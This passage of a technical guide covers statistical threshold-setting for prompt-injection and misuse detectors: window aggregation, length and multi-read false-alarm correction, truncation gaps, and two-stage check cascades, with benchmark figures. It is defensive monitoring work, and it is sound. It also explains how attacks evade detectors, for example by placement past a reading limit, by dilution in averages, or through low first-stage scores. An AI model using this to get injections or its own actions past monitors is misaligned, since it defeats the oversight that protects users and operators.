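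The policy also changed when treatment turned out to be more dangerous than doctors had thought, even though the test was as accurate as before. Doctors once treated infections freely with isoniazid, which they thought had virtually no side effects. In 1970, after several thousand people began taking it because of an outbreak on Capitol Hill in Washington, 19 developed signs of liver disease and two died. By 1974, the guidelines no longer recommended treating low-risk people over 35.

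### D-dimer tests

Researchers have tested a similar scheme on patients with a suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The body releases a substance called D-dimer when it breaks down clots, so a low level in the blood makes a clot unlikely and the patient can skip a chest scan. The traditional cut-off is 500 nanograms per millilitre.

The PEGeD study, *Diagnosis of Pulmonary Embolism with d-Dimer Adjusted to Clinical Probability* (2019), raised the d-dimer cut-off to 1,000 for patients whose symptoms and history made a clot unlikely and kept it at 500 for those with a moderate probability. All patients except those below their cut-off had a scan. The study followed 2,017 outpatients for three months to check for missed clots.

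The scheme ruled out a clot without a scan in 1,325 patients, and none of them had one during follow-up. The upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the share of these patients with a missed clot was 0.29%. The most informative patients were the 315 at low risk with a D-dimer level between 500 and 999, because they would have been scanned under the traditional cut-off. None of them had a clot either, though with fewer patients the upper limit was 1.2%. Under the scheme, 34.3% of patients were scanned. Keeping the cut-off at 500 for low-risk patients would have raised that to 51.9%.

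That is strong evidence for adjusting a cut-off to the probability of disease. But only 7.4% of the PEGeD patients had a pulmonary embolism, and the scheme did worse elsewhere. *Age-Adjusted and Clinical Probability Adapted D-Dimer Cutoffs to Rule Out Pulmonary Embolism* (Righini, Robert-Ebadi and Le Gal, 2024) describes a later check on 3,302 patients from other studies. The scheme would have ruled out a clot in 1,621 of them, but 38 of those (2.3%) had one. Nearly all the missed clots were among 414 patients whose D-dimer levels were below 1,000 but above a more cautious cut-off that rises with age, and 8.7% of that group had a clot.

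A higher base rate explains part of the difference. Several older studies had base rates of about 20%, roughly three times the odds in PEGeD. If the patients in the later check had a similar rate, that alone could raise PEGeD's upper limit from 0.29% to about 0.9%. The remaining gap suggests that the patients also differed in ways that changed the test's accuracy, or that doctors judged "low probability" differently.

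Results in high-risk patients suggest the same, though the numbers are small. *The diagnostic performance of the YEARS and Pulmonary Embolism Graduated D-dimer algorithms* studied people who had already had a clot. The scheme would have ruled out an embolism in 80 patients, but 2 of them had one. Righini and colleagues recommend the more cautious cut-off where more than 15% of patients have an embolism. An operator who copies another company's thresholds for "low-risk" channels faces the same problem, since channels with that label may differ in base rate or in the kind of text they carry.

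### The Gemini team's error weights

AI companies seldom publish how they weigh false alarms against missed attacks when they set thresholds. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) is an exception. It describes detectors that read the internal activity of Google's Gemini model to find users asking for help with cyberattacks. Choosing a threshold for this kind of user misuse is the same kind of problem as choosing one for prompt injection.

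They chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates. False alarms on ordinary prompts had a weight of 50 and missed attacks a weight of 5. False alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions, which closely resemble attacks, had a weight of only 2, because the team found occasional mistakes there acceptable. (That last weight affected how they compared detectors, but not the thresholds, since the data for choosing thresholds contained no such questions.)

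The weights apply to error rates, and a 1% false-positive rate covers far more prompts than a 1% miss rate, so they don't imply that a false alarm is ten times worse than a miss. Minimising 50*f* + 5(1 − *s*) puts the threshold where the likelihood ratio of the score is 50/5, or 10. Under the lowest-cost rule, that threshold is right if 1 prompt in 1,000 is an attack and a miss is about 100 times as bad as a false alarm, or if 1 in 100,000 is an attack and a miss is about 10,000 times as bad. The weights combine the rarity of attacks and the relative harm of a miss in one number, and Kramár and colleagues don't say how much each contributes. That works for a single stream of traffic, but an operator with several channels needs to keep the two apart, because copying the weights to a channel with a different base rate would implicitly change how bad a miss is assumed to be.

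The team also revised its weights after seeing the results. It first gave misses a weight of 1, which puts the threshold at a likelihood ratio of 50, and found that far too many attacks got through. For the type of detector it selected for further tests, raising the weight to 5 reduced the share of short, direct attacks missed from 16.7% to 8.6%. Among attacks that another model had disguised as stories, the share missed fell from 70% to 42%. False alarms on ordinary coding prompts rose from 0.2% to 0.7%. People often find it easier to choose between results like these than to decide in advance how much weight to give a miss, and an operator can work backwards from the preferred result to the relative weights it implies.

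## Correcting for document length and for the number of documents read

The thresholds so far rely on the detector giving each input a single score. For a long document, the detector usually scores short stretches of text, called windows, and a program combines the results into one score. A threshold that suits a two-line email can then raise an alarm on nearly every long report, even if the detector is equally accurate on every window.

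### Combining window scores

If a detector scores a long document all at once, one planted sentence may barely change the score. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector for planted instructions that lie dormant until the user says something like "thanks". To avoid this dilution, the detector scores 15 words at a time and starts a new window every 5 words, so any passage of up to 11 words fits entirely inside at least one window.

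The simplest way to combine the scores is to take the maximum, so that a document raises an alarm if any of its windows does. Another is to take the average. A rolling average falls between the two. It averages every run of *T* neighbouring scores and keeps the highest result:

$$\max_i \; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} x_{i+t}$$

With *T* = 1 this method gives the maximum score, and with *T* equal to the number of scores it gives the plain average. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) lists both this method and a weighted average that gives higher scores more weight. A temperature setting controls how much more. At a very low temperature the highest score gets nearly all the weight, and at a very high one all scores count equally. Attention, a more flexible version, learns from training examples which parts of the text should count most.

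The average works badly for short attacks. The detector from the previous section gives scores with a mean of 0 for harmless text and 4 for attacks, with a standard deviation of 1. If an attack fills one window out of 400, it raises the document's average by 4/400, or 0.01. This increase is hard to detect because the averages of harmless documents vary with a standard deviation of 0.05. Even with a threshold set to give 1% false alarms on documents of this length, the average would catch only about 2% of these attacks.

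The maximum has the opposite weakness, since one odd phrase can trigger an alarm. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes harmful-request detectors that flagged players discussing game strategy because individual words looked dangerous. It proposes requiring evidence from more than one part of the text. A rolling average does something similar on a small scale and works best when *T* is about the length of an attack.

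### How false alarms multiply

Suppose a harmless window has a probability *p* of scoring above the threshold. The chance that it stays below is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *N* independent windows all stay below is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. With the maximum, the document's false-positive rate is therefore

$$f_{\text{document}} = 1-(1-p)^N$$

At *p* = 0.1%, a document with one window has a false-positive rate of 0.1%. With 20 windows the rate is 2%, and with 400 it is 33%.

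To hold the document's rate at a chosen level α, an operator can solve for the rate allowed in each window:

$$p = 1-(1-\alpha)^{1/N} \approx \frac{\alpha}{N}$$

The approximation is good when α is small. A stricter limit on each window requires a higher threshold, so the detector misses more attacks. The table shows this effect for the same detector when the document's false-positive rate is fixed at 1% and the attack fills one window.

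| Windows | False-positive rate allowed per window | Threshold for the maximum | Attacks caught by the maximum | Attacks caught by the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2.33 | 95% | 95% |
| 20 | 0.05% | 3.29 | 76% | 8% |
| 400 | 0.0025% | 4.06 | 48% | 2% |

The maximum is much better than the average, but it still misses about half the attacks in the longest documents. The likelihood ratio of an alarm falls from 95 to 48. Leaving the threshold at 2.33 would be worse, because 98% of harmless documents with 400 windows would raise an alarm.

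Web pages made up of many separate comments have the same problem. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WAInjectBench*, tested detectors on text that web agents read, including 806 harmless comments and issue reports from 120 pages. A combination of five detectors, which raised an alarm if any one of them did, flagged 2.48% of these segments. The pages averaged 6.7 segments each, so the formula gives a false-positive rate of 15.5% per page. That figure is *WAInjectBench*'s own estimate, which assumes segments are flagged independently and is not a count of flagged pages.

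Combining the five detectors had already raised the false alarm rate on these segments to 2.48%, from at most 1.99% for any single detector. The five individual rates add up to exactly 2.48%, which suggests that the detectors raised their false alarms on different segments. Requiring a majority of the five to agree removed every false alarm in the test but cut the average share of attacks caught from 31% to 6%.

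### Why the formula overstates the problem

Windows are rarely independent. In Szczepaniak and colleagues' system, neighbouring windows share 10 of their 15 words, so a phrase that triggers an alarm in one will often trigger an alarm in the other. The second alarm adds nothing because the document has already been flagged.

Their measurements show how much this matters. They cut a collection of Hillary Clinton's emails into pieces of different lengths and ran the detector on 500 harmless pieces of each length, with a threshold of 0.5. The table compares two predictions for longer pieces, both based on the false-alarm rate measured at 20 words. One treats every window as independent, and the other treats every 20 words as a single independent chance of a false alarm.

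| Words | Windows | Predicted, windows independent | Predicted, one chance per 20 words | Measured false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | – | – | 6.4% |
| 50 | 8 | 23% | 15% | 17.0% |
| 100 | 18 | 45% | 28% | 30.6% |
| 250 | 48 | 80% | 56% | 58.4% |
| 500 | 98 | 96% | 81% | 85.6% |
| 1,000 | 198 | 99.9% | 96% | 98.4% |

The multiplication formula is exact only for independent windows, though Szczepaniak and colleagues call it exact. Counting every window as a separate chance of a false alarm overstates the false-positive rate at each length in the table. Counting one chance per 20 words comes much closer, though it slightly understates the rate.

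The detector separated attacks from harmless documents almost equally well at every length. Its AUROC fell only from 1.0000 at 20 words to 0.9978 at 2,000. At 2,000 words, the fixed threshold flagged all 500 harmless documents, but a threshold high enough to flag none of them would still have caught 97% of the attacks.

This loss is far smaller than in the worked example, probably because the attacks were unusually easy to recognise. A program had assembled them from fixed lists of sentence patterns, triggers and instructions, and the detector had been trained on that program's output. When Szczepaniak and colleagues tested it on 100-word documents containing patterns and wording it hadn't seen, it caught 88% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 4.7%. A detector with less separation between its scores for attacks and for harmless documents will lose more on long documents.

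### Setting thresholds by length band

The safest approach is to measure whole documents, because the overlap and correlation between windows are hard to predict. The operator sorts a channel's harmless samples into length bands, runs the complete system on each document, including the step that combines the windows, and chooses a threshold for each band from the document scores. This method does not assume that windows are independent.

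The bands can be fairly broad. In the worked example, doubling the number of windows from 400 to 800 raises the threshold by only about 0.16. Bands that each cover a fourfold range of lengths, such as 125 to 500 words and 500 to 2,000, would keep the error small. Finer bands would each contain fewer harmless samples, so their thresholds would need larger safety margins.

Length bands don't remove the need to measure each channel separately. Szczepaniak and colleagues chose a threshold to give 5% false alarms on Enron emails, then used it on other collections at their natural lengths:

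| Collection | Median words | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Enron emails (held-out set) | 200 | 5.8% |
| Clinton emails | 200 | 9.3% |
| C4 (web pages) | 212 | 17.7% |
| Wikipedia | 979 | 46.0% |
| GovReport (US government reports) | 6,690 | 83.9% |

They attribute the increase to the number of windows rather than the kind of text. Length explains most of the figure for government reports. Scaling up the Enron rate in proportion to length predicts about 87%, close to the measured 83.9%. But the same calculation gives predictions that are too low for Wikipedia, at 25%, and for C4, at 6%. C4's median length is almost the same as Enron's, though some very long pages could account for part of its gap. The kind of text also matters. When they cropped every document to 100 words and recalibrated, the rate was 3.6% on Enron, 6.3% on C4 and 8.5% on Wikipedia.

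Changing the window size does not remove the need to change the threshold. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on scientific papers, résumés, code changes and email threads, most of them thousands of tokens (words or parts of words) long. On the benchmark's synthetic documents, Prompt Guard 2 flagged between 41% and 95% of the harmless ones, depending on the task, and missed at most 5% of attacks. ProtectAI's detector flagged no harmless documents and missed every attack.

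*LongPIBench* also tried splitting documents into segments of various sizes and flagging a document if the detector flagged any of its segments. Smaller segments reduced misses but caused many more false alarms, and no detector had a good balance between the two at any size. The extra false alarms are expected from the multiplication formula, since halving the segment size doubles the number of chances for one. The benchmark doesn't report results with a new threshold for each segment size, so it's unclear how many of these detectors would achieve a good balance if their thresholds were corrected for length.

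### Whether longer documents carry more attacks

Equal false-positive rates in every length band are a reasonable starting point, but the thresholds that minimize the combined harm from false alarms and missed attacks also depend on the base rate of attacks in each band. If long documents are more likely to contain an attack, their threshold should be lower than the one that equalizes false-positive rates.

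The likelihood ratio shows how the two effects combine. Assume that an attack fills one window, that it is equally likely to be in any of the *N* windows, and that the windows are independent. If the attack is in window *i*, only that window's score has a different distribution from a harmless document's, so the evidence changes by a factor of *L*(*x*ᵢ). Averaging over the possible positions gives the likelihood ratio for the whole document:

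$$L_{\text{document}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(x_i)$$

When one window's likelihood ratio is much higher than the rest, this is close to that ratio divided by *N*. A high score is weaker evidence in a long document because a harmless document of that length has more windows that could produce one.

If documents of every length are equally likely to contain an attack, the highest-scoring window in a 400-window document needs a likelihood ratio about 400 times as large to trigger an alarm as the window in a one-window document. For the emails in the previous section's example, this raises the threshold from 2.58 to 4.07. If the longer document is instead 400 times as likely to contain an attack, the two factors cancel and the threshold stays at 2.58. The operator would then accept many more false alarms on long documents because many more of them would contain attacks.

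Most channels probably fall between these extremes, and the number of people who can write in a document is likely to matter more than its length. A forum page with 400 comments gives up to 400 strangers a chance to plant an injection, while a 400-paragraph report by one author gives an attacker about the same opportunity as a short note by that author. Length also makes no difference when a site operator uses a server setting to add an injection to every page.

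An operator can check whether risk rises with document length by dividing the channel's confirmed attacks into the same length bands as its traffic. If attacks are rare, each band may contain too few for a reliable comparison. In that case, it is more defensible to assume one base rate for documents with a single author and a higher one for comment threads than to assume that every extra word adds risk.

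### What truncation leaves unread

Some detectors keep false alarms from multiplying with document length by reading only the start of each document. Of the fifteen detectors that Liu compared on tool outputs, seven read only the first 512 tokens and four read only the first 2,048. The other four, Sheltron and three versions of Prompt Guard, split long inputs into windows and take the highest score.

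A 512-token limit is about 380 words, at roughly three words for every four tokens. A detector with that limit reads about 6% of a 6,690-word government report, so it would miss about 94% of attacks placed at random in the report, even if it caught every attack in the part it read. Its false-positive rate could still look very good, because text it never reads can't cause a false alarm.

Attackers don't have to place text at random, and moving an injection further down seems to cost them little. *LongPIBench* placed injections at the front, middle and end of long documents and measured how often a language model, Llama-3.1-8B, followed them:

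| Task | Front | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing a paper | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Screening a résumé | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Summarising email | 62% | 71% | 70% |
| Reviewing code | 53% | 85% | 87% |

An attack beyond the detector's limit was therefore at least as likely to work as one near the start. The test used one model and about 100 documents per task, so chance could explain the small differences, but the increase for code review is too large for that.

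Tests on short inputs won't reveal that a detector misses text beyond its length limit. In Szczepaniak and colleagues' runs on AgentDojo, half of the tool outputs had fewer than about 600 characters, which is well within 512 tokens. An operator who plants test attacks in a channel's own documents should put some of them near the end of the longest ones. If the detector can't be made to read everything, the operator can cut the agent's copy where the detector stops reading, so that the agent never reads unchecked text, or send the whole document to a second check.

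### Very long prompts in the Gemini study

Kramár and colleagues compared several ways of combining token scores on prompts of up to about a million tokens. They used probes, small classifiers that score each token using Gemini's internal activity. The probes detect misuse requests, not prompt injections, but finding a short harmful passage in a very long input is a similar task.

The team surrounded ordinary coding requests with whole code repositories to make harmless prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens. It made long attacks in much the same way, placing the harmful request before the code, after it or just before the last repository. All the probes except the one in the last row of the table were trained only on short prompts. The team also chose every threshold on short prompts.

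| How the probe combines token scores | False alarms, short prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Missed attacks, short prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Attention over the whole prompt | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| Maximum of a moving average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% |
| Sum of several maximums | 0.3% | 7.8% | 15.3% | 0.4% |
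| Sum of 20 maximums | 1.1% | 82.1% | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Attention within rolling windows | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Attention over the whole prompt, with long training prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% |

(A probe with several maximums learns several different scores for each token, takes the highest value of each and adds them up.)

Averaging failed almost completely, as the dilution arithmetic predicts. Attention over the whole prompt did little better, even though it had learned in training which tokens to favour. The probe that added up 20 maximums missed none of the long attacks, but adding code to harmless requests raised its false-positive rate from about 1% to 82%. Under the multiplication formula, that increase corresponds to about 150 independent chances of a false alarm, far fewer than the number of tokens.

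Attention within rolling windows was the best compromise among the probes trained on short prompts. This probe calculates a weighted average over each run of 10 tokens and uses the highest average. It raises an alarm only when neighbouring tokens support it, but the rest of the prompt can't dilute the result.

The differences between the leading probes are less certain than they look in the table. A false-positive rate of 1.2% is 10 alarms among 812 harmless prompts, so the true rate could be between about 0.6% and 2.3%. The team didn't choose new thresholds for the long prompts, so the table doesn't show how well each probe could do with a threshold set for that length band. The 82% might fall sharply with a higher threshold. Averaging is less likely to improve this way, since it removes most of the difference between attacks and harmless prompts before any threshold applies.

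Training on long prompts worked as well as changing the method, with 1.2% false alarms and 1.3% misses, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short prompts. The internal activity for so many prompts of a million tokens each didn't fit in the processors' memory, so the team had to keep moving data in and out during training. The extra cost would be much smaller for an operator whose documents run to 5,000 words.

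### Tasks that read many documents

False alarms also accumulate when an agent reads many short documents. If a task involves *n* reads and any alarm stops it, the share of harmless tasks stopped is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ, where *f* is now the false-positive rate per document.

Liu's replays of harmless tasks allow a direct test of the formula. The 97 AgentDojo tasks produced 339 tool outputs, an average of 3.5 per task, and the 675 τ-bench tasks produced 1,533, an average of 2.3. Liu counted a task as blocked if the detector flagged any of its outputs. The predictions below use these averages in the formula.

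| Detector | Benchmark | Outputs flagged | Tasks blocked, predicted | Tasks blocked, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | AgentDojo | 30.1% | 71.4% | 69.1% |
| PIGuard | AgentDojo | 29.5% | 70.5% | 59.8% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | AgentDojo | 31.9% | 73.9% | 53.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | AgentDojo | 0.6% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | τ-bench | 66.9% | 91.9% | 80.3% |
| PIGuard | τ-bench | 11.0% | 23.3% | 20.9% |

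The formula is roughly right but usually predicts too many blocked tasks. False alarms probably cluster, since a task that calls the same tool several times gets similar outputs, and a detector that flags one is likely to flag the others. Using the average number of outputs for every task also inflates the prediction. Suppose one task has a single output, another has six, and the detector flags 30% of outputs independently. The first task has a 30% chance of being blocked and the second has an 88% chance, for an average of 59%. Treating both as having 3.5 outputs gives 71%.

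Because false positives cluster, two detectors with nearly the same false-positive rate can cause very different amounts of disruption. Prompt Guard 1 flagged slightly more AgentDojo outputs than ProtectAI v2 did, but blocked far fewer tasks. If an alarm stops the whole task, the operator should therefore measure both the share of documents flagged and the share of harmless tasks stopped.

The more documents an agent reads in a task, the lower the false-positive rate per document needs to be. With 100 independent reads and a 1% false-positive rate, false alarms would stop 63% of harmless tasks. If the documents were web pages and 1 in 100,000 contained an attack, about 1 task in 1,000 would encounter one. Stopping no more than 5% of harmless tasks would require a false-positive rate of about 0.05% per document. If each document had 400 windows, the false-positive rate per window could be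 at most about 1 in 780,000, and the detector in the worked example would then catch only 24% of attacks.

Reading more documents doesn't by itself justify a higher threshold. Each extra document adds a chance of a real attack as well as a chance of a false alarm, so the threshold that minimizes expected loss is the same for each document as long as the losses from a missed attack and a false alarm stay the same. The loss from a false alarm often grows, though, because stopping an agent on its ninetieth read discards much more work than stopping it on its first.

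Removing only the flagged document avoids most of that loss. A task with 100 reads and a 1% false-positive rate then loses one harmless document on average and can usually continue. The operator can still stop the task after several alarms. If reads are independent, about 8% of these harmless tasks would have three or more. Removing each flagged document immediately is essential because a single attack may raise only one alarm.

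## Deciding when a cheap check should hand over to a costlier one

Even at the lowest-cost threshold, the detector in the worked example blocks 99 harmless web pages for each attack it stops. Raising the threshold would block fewer harmless pages but let more attacks through. The alternative is to add a second check that is more accurate but slower and more expensive to run, such as a large language model. The detector, as the first check, would still read every page, and the second check would read only the pages the detector flags.

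### Two checks in series

In the simplest arrangement, the system raises an alarm only if both checks do. Write $s_1$ and $f_1$ for the first check's sensitivity and false-positive rate, and $s_2$ and $f_2$ for the second's. If the checks err independently, so that a mistake by one makes the same mistake by the other no more likely, the rates multiply:

$$s = s_1 s_2, \qquad f = f_1 f_2, \qquad \frac{s}{f} = \frac{s_1}{f_1} \times \frac{s_2}{f_2}$$

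Here is the result for a first check with 95% sensitivity and 5% false positives, followed by a second with 90% and 1%:

| | First check alone | Second check alone | Both must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95% | 90% | 85.5% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Likelihood ratio of an alarm | 19 | 90 | 1,710 |
| PPV, web pages | 0.02% | 0.09% | 1.7% |
| PPV, emails | 0.2% | 0.9% | 15% |
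| PPV, skills | 28% | 65% | 97% |

An alarm from both checks is much stronger evidence of an attack than an alarm from either alone, but the pair also misses more attacks than either. The pair can't catch more attacks than the first check does, because the second check runs only on inputs the first one flags. Even with a perfect second check, the pair would catch 95% of attacks, the same as the first check alone.

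The first check should therefore have a low threshold and produce many false alarms. The best low-compute detector in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations at a 1% false-positive rate, which is too few for a detector working alone. The paper suggests running it as a first check at a false-positive rate of 20–40%, where it catches far more. A false alarm at that stage uses some computing time and never reaches a user.

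### When both checks make the same mistakes

A tutorial that quotes an attack is likely to set off both checks, so their errors are rarely independent. Suppose the second check still has a 1% false-positive rate overall, but wrongly confirms 20% of the first check's false alarms. The pair's false-positive rate is then 5% × 20%, or 1%, and the likelihood ratio falls from 1,710 to 85.5. The PPV drops to 0.09% for web pages, 0.8% for emails and 64% for skills, slightly worse than with the second check alone.

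This is the worst case for these two checks. The pair raises a false alarm only when both checks do, so its false alarm rate can't exceed the lower of their two rates, which is 1%. At that limit, the first check adds no evidence and only saves money by reducing how much the second has to read. How much the misses overlap matters much less, because the pair's sensitivity is between 85% and 90% regardless.

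*Agentic Security* (Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues, 2026) works through the same problem for tools that automatically attack a model and score whether each attack succeeded. In its example, 50 of 1,000 attempts succeed. A scorer that looks for telltale phrases reports 330 successes, of which 45 are real. If an independent second scorer with 85% sensitivity and a 10% false-positive rate reviews those 330, it confirms about 67, of which 38 are real.

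They describe dependence with a number ρ, between 0 and 1, for how often the second check behaves like the first instead of judging for itself. If it copies the first check's alarm with probability ρ, its likelihood ratio becomes

$$\frac{\rho + (1-\rho)\,s_2}{\rho + (1-\rho)\,f_2}$$

At ρ = 0, the second check's likelihood ratio is the usual $s_2/f_2$. At ρ = 1, it is exactly 1, so the second check adds no information. Noumi and colleagues mention copying only on inputs that the first check got wrong, but the ratio reaches exactly 1 only if the copying applies to every input. Even at ρ = 0.1, the second check's likelihood ratio in the table falls from 90 to about 8.

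Two prompts to one model are close to this extreme, because the same model tends to fail on the same inputs whatever the wording. Noumi and colleagues call such a pair "one detector with extra latency". They recommend a second check that differs in something important, such as a model from another provider, another kind of evidence, or a fixed rule about a property the first model can't fake. For an agent, the second check might look at the action the agent is about to take rather than at the text again.

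Giving the two checks different designs helps make their errors independent, but doesn't guarantee it. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared a simple word-frequency classifier with a small neural network at detecting jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model break its rules. Their errors overlapped by 23%, although the paper treats the two as failing on different inputs. Each was wrong on about 4% of the test prompts, so independent errors would have overlapped by only 2% to 4%, depending on how overlap is counted.

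An operator can measure the dependence between the two checks by running the second check on the first check's false alarms from the channel. If the second check flags none of 300 false alarms, its false-positive rate on them is probably below 1%. If the first check flags 5% of harmless inputs, collecting 300 false alarms takes about 6,000 harmless inputs. The second check's false-positive rate on ordinary traffic can't replace this measurement, because the second check only receives inputs that the first check has flagged.

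Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma (2026), in *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction*, describe a system that tries a cheap language model before an expensive one. The cheap model answers the easy half of the questions perfectly and passes on the hard half. The expensive model would answer all the easy questions and 20% of the hard ones correctly, for an average of 60%. Applying that average to the questions it receives would predict 80% accuracy for the system, but because it receives only hard questions, the system's actual accuracy is 60%.

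The second check may also return no answer, for example because the call times out or the model's provider blocks the text. Noumi and colleagues found that scoring tools often record such cases as failed attacks. If a share $u_1$ of attacks and $u_0$ of harmless inputs get no answer, and the system treats no answer as harmless, the likelihood ratio is multiplied by $(1-u_1)/(1-u_0)$. Attacks are probably more likely than harmless text to trigger a provider's block, so this usually weakens the check. An agent's operator should treat "no answer" as a separate result and at least attach a warning to the input.

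### What a first check saves

Every input incurs the cost of the first check, $c_1$. If the first check passes on a share *e* of inputs, the escalation rate, the average cost per input is

$$C = c_1 + e\,c_2$$

where $c_2$ is the cost of the second check. The escalation rate in the example is about 5% for web pages and emails and 6.8% for skills. If the first check costs a twentieth as much as the second, the pair costs about a tenth as much per web page as running the second check on everything. The first check saves money as long as

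$$e < 1 - \frac{c_1}{c_2}$$

Elbakoury and colleagues derive the same condition in terms of the share of inputs that the cheap model settles, which has to exceed $c_1/c_2$.

Majhi and colleagues' costs show how much the choice of first check matters. Their neural network costs $6.80 per million prompts. Running a word-frequency classifier first, at $0.17 per million, saves money if it escalates fewer than 97.5% of prompts to the network. Their slightly more accurate classifier costs $2.77, so it must escalate fewer than 59% to save money. In a test on unfamiliar attacks it escalated 20.3%, which brings the total cost of both checks to $4.15 per million. The paper reports $3.58, which appears to leave out the first check's cost on the prompts it escalates.

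The calculation also has to allow for length, because language model providers charge by the amount of text. Without a correction for length, long documents make up a disproportionate share of what the first check escalates. If 5% of documents go to the second check and are ten times as long as the rest, they contain about a third of all the text, so the second check costs about a third as much as it would on every document, rather than a twentieth. In a more extreme example from Elbakoury and colleagues, the requests sent to the expensive model are 100 times as long as the others, which reduces a 17-fold saving to 1.5-fold.

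### Which inputs the second check should see

One design sends every input that scores above a low threshold on the first check to a second check, whose result is final. This works only if attacks rarely get very low scores on the first check and the second check is reliable enough to overrule even a very high first score.

The other design uses the first check to decide both very low and very high scores, and sends only the scores in between to the second check. This requires fewer second checks and lets a very high score raise an alarm by itself. But it also assumes that such a score nearly always means an attack, and whether that holds depends on the channel's base rate of attacks.

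GuardChain, built by Majhi and colleagues, blocks prompts that score above 0.65, allows those that score below 0.35, and escalates the rest. More than half of the prompts in their main test set were attacks. If a detector's scores are accurate probabilities for an even mix of attacks and harmless inputs, a web page that scores 0.65 has about a 1 in 54,000 chance of containing an attack, which is too low to justify blocking it. Under the same assumption, a skill that scores just below 0.35 has about a 1 in 92 chance of being an attack, and GuardChain's rule would let it through.

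*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions* also escalates the middle, but defines it as the inputs closest to the median score, and averages the two checks' scores instead of requiring both to raise an alarm. Escalating the highest or lowest scores instead gave less consistent results. However, half of the conversations in each of the paper's test sets were high-stakes, so the median fell roughly at the boundary between the two groups. On a channel where 1 input in 100,000 contains an attack, the median is a typical harmless input. Escalating the middle 40% would use the whole budget on ordinary pages, and nearly every attack would miss the second check.

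Both designs fail when the first check gives attacks confidently low scores. Majhi and colleagues tested GuardChain on 3,196 attacks from sources absent from its training data. Its first classifier labelled 2,307 of them (72%) harmless, and escalating the inputs with middling scores recovered only 397. The second check, a neural network, caught 97.5% of the attacks when it was run on every input, though the paper's figures imply that it also flagged about 41 of the 100 harmless prompts in that test. Widening the middle band helps only if the missed attacks score just outside it. Sending a small random sample of low-scoring inputs to the second check is more dependable, and at least shows the operator what the first check is missing.

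### A rule for each channel

The value of a second look is the chance of an attack times the harm it would prevent, minus its cost. The cost includes the second check's own false alarms. If an input has probability *p* of being an attack after the first check and would otherwise go through, the value is

$$V = p\,s_2\,c_{\text{miss}} - (1-p)\,f_2\,c_{\text{false alarm}} - c_2$$

The cost of the first check doesn't appear because the operator has already paid it. Elbakoury and colleagues warn that subtracting it from the cost of the next step, as one would when choosing between two models at the start, makes a system escalate too often.

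Setting *V* above zero gives the lowest odds at which a second look is worthwhile:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{c_2 + f_2\,c_{\text{false alarm}}}{s_2\,c_{\text{miss}} - c_2}$$

Suppose a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms and a second check costs a hundredth of a false alarm. The cut-off is then odds of about 1 to 4,500. (At the earlier ratio of 1,000 to 1, this second check would be too weak for skills. One that it cleared would still have odds of about 1 to 485 of being an attack, so refusing every skill would be cheaper.)

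If the first score is high enough to justify an alarm already, the second look is valuable because it might prevent a false one. The same reasoning gives an upper cut-off:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} < \frac{(1-f_2)\,c_{\text{false alarm}} - c_2}{(1-s_2)\,c_{\text{miss}} + c_2}$$

In the example, this is about 1 to 10. Above those odds, waiting for the second check does more harm by wrongly clearing attacks than good by preventing false alarms.

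These two cut-offs are the same in every channel, but the scores that correspond to them are not. To find the scores, suppose the first check's scores follow two normal curves, as in the earlier example, with means of 0 for harmless inputs and 3.29 for attacks. (A threshold of 1.645 then gives the 95% and 5% in the table.) Dividing each cut-off by the channel's prior odds gives the likelihood ratio that a score needs, and hence the thresholds:

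| Channel | Let through below | Alarm at once above | Harmless inputs escalated | Attacks let through without a second look | Attacks raising an alarm at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 2.59 | 4.44 | 0.5% | 24% | 13% |
| Emails | 1.89 | 3.74 | 2.9% | 8% | 33% |
| Skills | 0.27 | 2.12 | 38% | 0.1% | 88% |

A second check is worthwhile for more than a third of harmless skills but only 1 in 200 harmless web pages. A single escalation rate for all three channels would mean either too many second checks on web pages or too few on skills.

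In the example, making the second check free would only halve the lower cut-off, from 1 in 4,500 to 1 in 9,000, because half of the cost of escalating a harmless input comes from the 1% chance that the second check raises a false alarm on it.

### When to skip the first check

The first check is worth having only if it saves more than the attacks it lets through cost. If the first check costs a twentieth as much as the second, and keeps its 5% false-positive rate, it saves about 0.0185 false alarms' worth per input. The attacks that it misses and the second check would have caught cost

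$$\pi\,(1-s_1)\,s_2\,c_{\text{miss}} = 4.5\,\pi$$

The first check breaks even at a base rate of about 1 in 240. Emails and web pages are far below that rate. Skills are well above it, at 1 in 50, so using the first check on them would cost about five times what it saves.

In theory, lowering the threshold for skills to 0.27 fixes this, because the first check then misses hardly any attacks. But the first check is worthwhile only if it misses fewer than about 1 in 160 attacks, and showing that would take about 470 test attacks without a single miss. With the 1,000 skills a day in the earlier traffic example, it would save the equivalent of at most 11 false alarms a day. Sending every skill to the second check is much simpler.

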